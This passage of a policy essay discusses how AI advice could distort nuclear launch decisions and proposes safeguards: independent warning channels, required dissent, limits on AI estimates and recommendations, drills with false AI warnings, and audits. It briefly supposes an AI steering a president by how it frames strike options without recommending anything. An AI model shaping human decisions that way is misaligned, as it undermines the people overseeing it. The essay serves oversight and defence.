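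The summary gives no figures, so it is unclear how many players fell short or by how much. Weiner and Kütt (*Nuclear Biscuit*, 2025) deposited transcripts of the players' actions and interviews for release in December 2025, which lets other researchers check the conclusion. Students are poor substitutes for a president, although presidents rarely practise this decision either. The players had about twice the seven minutes in Blair's timeline, which makes the result more worrying.

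The options presented to a president may matter as much as the time available to decide. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, describes how a clearly inferior option can make an otherwise unacceptable one seem attractive by comparison. If a president sees three strikes that would kill 5, 20 and 45 million people, the smallest may look moderate, but it might not if the list also included waiting for confirmation. An AI that drafts the list could influence the decision this way without recommending anything, as could the officers who draft it now.

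Human control also doesn't guarantee restraint. In a 2017 study by Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino, Americans read about a war with Iran in which a nuclear strike could save 20,000 American troops. Scientific American reports that about 56 per cent approved of a strike that would kill 100,000 Iranians, and 48 per cent approved of one that would kill two million. The respondents were not facing incoming missiles. Time to think can correct factual mistakes, but it may do little to change the mind of someone who considers the strike justified.

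### Protecting the chance to think

Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that governments must turn the broad principle of human authority into operational safeguards. The experiments and accidents suggest several such safeguards, some of which would cost little.

Independent warning channels would give officers a way to catch a machine's mistake, as the direct lines from the sensors did in 1979. Tao proposes that militaries train their AI systems differently from one another and never feed one system's output into another. Similarly, a team of people could assess the sensor data without seeing the AI's conclusion, and record its own before comparing the two.

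A rough calculation shows why this could matter more than adding people. Suppose an officer who examines the data catches nine out of ten false warnings from an AI. Three officers who examine the data independently would all miss the same false warning only once in 1,000. But suppose that in 30 per cent of cases the AI's output is so convincing that an officer accepts it without examining the data. If all three find the same outputs convincing, they will together approve about 30 per cent of the false warnings. A fourth officer who saw the same screen would hardly change this, but one who had not seen the AI's conclusion would cut it to about 3 per cent.

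Required dissent would give someone the job of arguing that the warning is false, or that a strike would be a mistake. After a missile warning, this might be one officer with 30 seconds to state the best evidence that no attack is under way. In a longer crisis, it could resemble the two groups that criticised each other's plans during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. But people may discount an objection they know is part of the procedure. In experiments by the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues (2001), people who sincerely disagreed stimulated more original thinking than people assigned to play devil's advocate. Choosing advisers who really disagree might therefore work better, though presidents often pick people who share their views.

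Consultation would be easiest to expand when there is no deadline. An expert quoted in NTI's *Risky Business* proposes requiring the president to at least consult the cabinet, military advisers and the National Security Council when a nuclear decision is not urgent. The expert sees little benefit in leaving such a decision to one person. The requirement would protect deliberation in a crisis like a regional war without slowing the response to a missile attack. A president could still ignore the advice, and might try to avoid the requirement by declaring the situation urgent.

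Governments could also limit what AI may recommend. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports on a meeting of more than 60 specialists in AI and nuclear weapons, held in Washington in February 2026. Its policy options include clear limits on AI in launch-related functions and measures to stop AI spreading from less sensitive tasks into more sensitive ones. One panellist argued that slow human channels, such as diplomatic messages, can calm a crisis.

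An AI could be allowed to report that two sensors had detected 12 objects, but not to estimate the chance of an attack or propose a strike. Tao's volunteers received both an estimate and a recommendation, so the experiment cannot show which of the two influenced them. Banning only recommendations might achieve little if the estimate had the same effect. But a ban on estimates would leave officers to judge on their own how likely an attack was.

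Regular tests with false AI outputs could show whether any of these measures worked. The Federation of American Scientists suggests testing how people and AI perform as a team, not only how the AI performs alone. Such tests could be frequent, unlike nuclear crises. By the 3/n rule, if officers rejected the AI's false warnings in each of 300 realistic drills, they would probably accept fewer than 1 per cent of such warnings. Some drills should include correct warnings that look implausible, since officers could otherwise get a perfect score by rejecting everything. However, officers who know that most alarms are drills may behave differently from officers who think an alarm is real.

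### Whether anyone could check

A rival would find most of these safeguards very hard to verify. Inspectors could visit a command post and see an officer at the console, but they could not see whether the officer would think before approving a machine's recommendation. The host government could also change the software within minutes of the inspectors leaving. And no government would willingly let a rival study its NC3, because the rival could use what it learned to plan an attack on it.

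In resolution 80/23, the General Assembly asked nuclear states to publish their policies and voluntarily inform international forums about how they carry them out, as far as national security allowed. This is less demanding than inspection. Su and colleagues suggest that nuclear-armed states discuss which features of AI systems they find destabilising, and begin with goals they can reach soon. Two governments could, for example, agree that no AI may transmit a launch order, and each describe in general terms the human steps that prevent it. Neither could be sure that the other was telling the truth, but they would find out whether they meant the same thing by "human control".

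Verification by a rival matters most for measures that a state would adopt only if its enemy did too. Separate warning channels, drills with false outputs and wider consultation depend less on it, because they mainly protect a state from its own mistakes. A government would want its officers to catch a false alarm whatever its rivals did. Domestic auditors could check the results, much as Congress's auditors examined NORAD's computers after the false alarms of 1979 and 1980. Auditors with security clearances could read the records of every drill, count how often officers accepted a false warning, and ask how long they had looked at the data first.
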